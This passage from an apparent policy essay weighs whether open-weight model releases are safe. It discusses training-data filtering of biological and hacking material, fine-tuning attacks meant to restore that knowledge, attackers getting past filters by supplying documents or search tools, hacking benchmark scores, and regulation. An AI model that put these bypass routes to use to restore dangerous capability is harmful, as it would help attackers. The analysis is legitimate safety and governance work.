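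The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 novels. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. This is good evidence for the third premise in cases where the model lacks a body of facts. An attacker would need a lot of the right text and would have to spend much more on training than it takes to remove a refusal.

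But the filtered models could still read and apply the missing dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker can therefore get round the filter without training the model further, by giving it the right document or connecting it to a search tool.

Partial cuts to training data seem to do less. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and also cut several biology-related collections to about half their usual size. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full collections, and found that gpt-oss did about as well at biology as they would have expected without the cut. Training on half as many textbooks may still expose a model to most of the facts on a subject, because textbooks repeat each other.

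Hacking is harder to remove for a different reason, which is that repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding out why it crashes. A model that learns to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about a fault, test it and try again has learned much of what an attacker needs, even if its training includes no examples of attacks. Moonshot removed the security material, but most of the increase in hacking skill still occurred. We would expect this if the skill depends largely on general coding and persistence.

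This conclusion is less firm because Moonshot started K3.1 Pro from a copy of K3, so its weights probably still held whatever K3 had learned about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' models, by contrast, were never trained on the removed text. A coding model trained from scratch without security material might be considerably worse at hacking than K3.1 Pro, though nobody has published such an experiment at that scale.

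Moonshot's test also gives the model a hint and the source code, which supply much of the information that filtering is meant to remove, as the prompt did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Such help can matter a great deal, as K3's results in Jiang and colleagues' simulated networks showed. Filtering might therefore hinder an attacker without such help more than it hindered the model in Moonshot's test.

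The difference between facts and general skills complicates the argument that release is safe. A developer can make a model that lacks certain facts, and that gap seems to last reasonably well after release. But the abilities that LeCun called missing, such as reasoning and planning, are general skills. Customers pay for them, so developers work hard to improve them and have little reason to remove them.

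### Compared with what?

Both companies justified publication partly by comparing their models with others. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. It also said that open weights help people who audit old software, and that capability should spread gradually.

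The claim about closed models is plausible. On ExploitBench, which is built on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Moonshot gives K3.1 Pro 74.7%, compared with 83.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The other three models came out in September 2026, so their scores can't confirm the three-month part of the claim. The official July tests offer a rough check. The leading American models of that time averaged 76.2%, just above K3.1 Pro's score, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though a different team ran that test and may have set it up differently.

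If this is right, by November an attacker could download a model roughly as good at this task as the best closed models were in July. K3 had scored 32.2% in the official test. Someone who judged K3 harmless because it was weak at writing browser attacks would have had less than four months before Moonshot published a much stronger successor.

Moonshot's rule, which is based on distance from the frontier, limits how fast open models may follow the leaders but sets no level of capability at which releases must stop. A model three months behind the leaders would always satisfy it. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leaders a year from now could complete tasks nearly six times as long as one three months behind today.

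Comparison with other open models has the same weakness. On Moonshot's internal test, K3.1 Pro is almost 48 points better than K3, the company's July model, but nearly 5 points worse than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model that was already available. Measured against DeepSeek's model, K3.1 Pro appears to add no marginal risk. DeepSeek could then use K3.1 Pro as the comparison for its own next release.

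More tests suggest this baseline is rising quickly. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, had models break into two simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED report, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, and a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved customers completed about 81%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

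In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. They recommended considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, takes a similar view. When it decided to publish its Inkling models, it mainly considered whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. But in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company argues that finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is important but not enough. It proposes widening access in stages, with each stage depending on evidence from the one before. A model it holds back today might become safe to publish later, once defenders have had time to prepare.

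OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute standard of this sort, because it depends on how much the model helps a novice and not on what other companies have released. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote it, applies it and can revise it. Moonshot could also have set a fixed limit, such as a maximum score on a hacking test after fine-tuning. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test, so any limit strict enough to matter would probably have stopped the release.

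### What governments require

Governments leave most of this to the developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the dangers, and report serious incidents. It exempts open-source models from some of its duties but not from these. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Neither law sets a level of ability above which weights must stay private. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The draft was still open for comment that month, and it isn't clear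 whether it would cover a general model like K3.1 Pro. Özcan and colleagues argue that governance of whether, when and how to publish powerful weights lags behind the models. They want a tiered system in which developers may release models more openly if they first show that doing so is safe.
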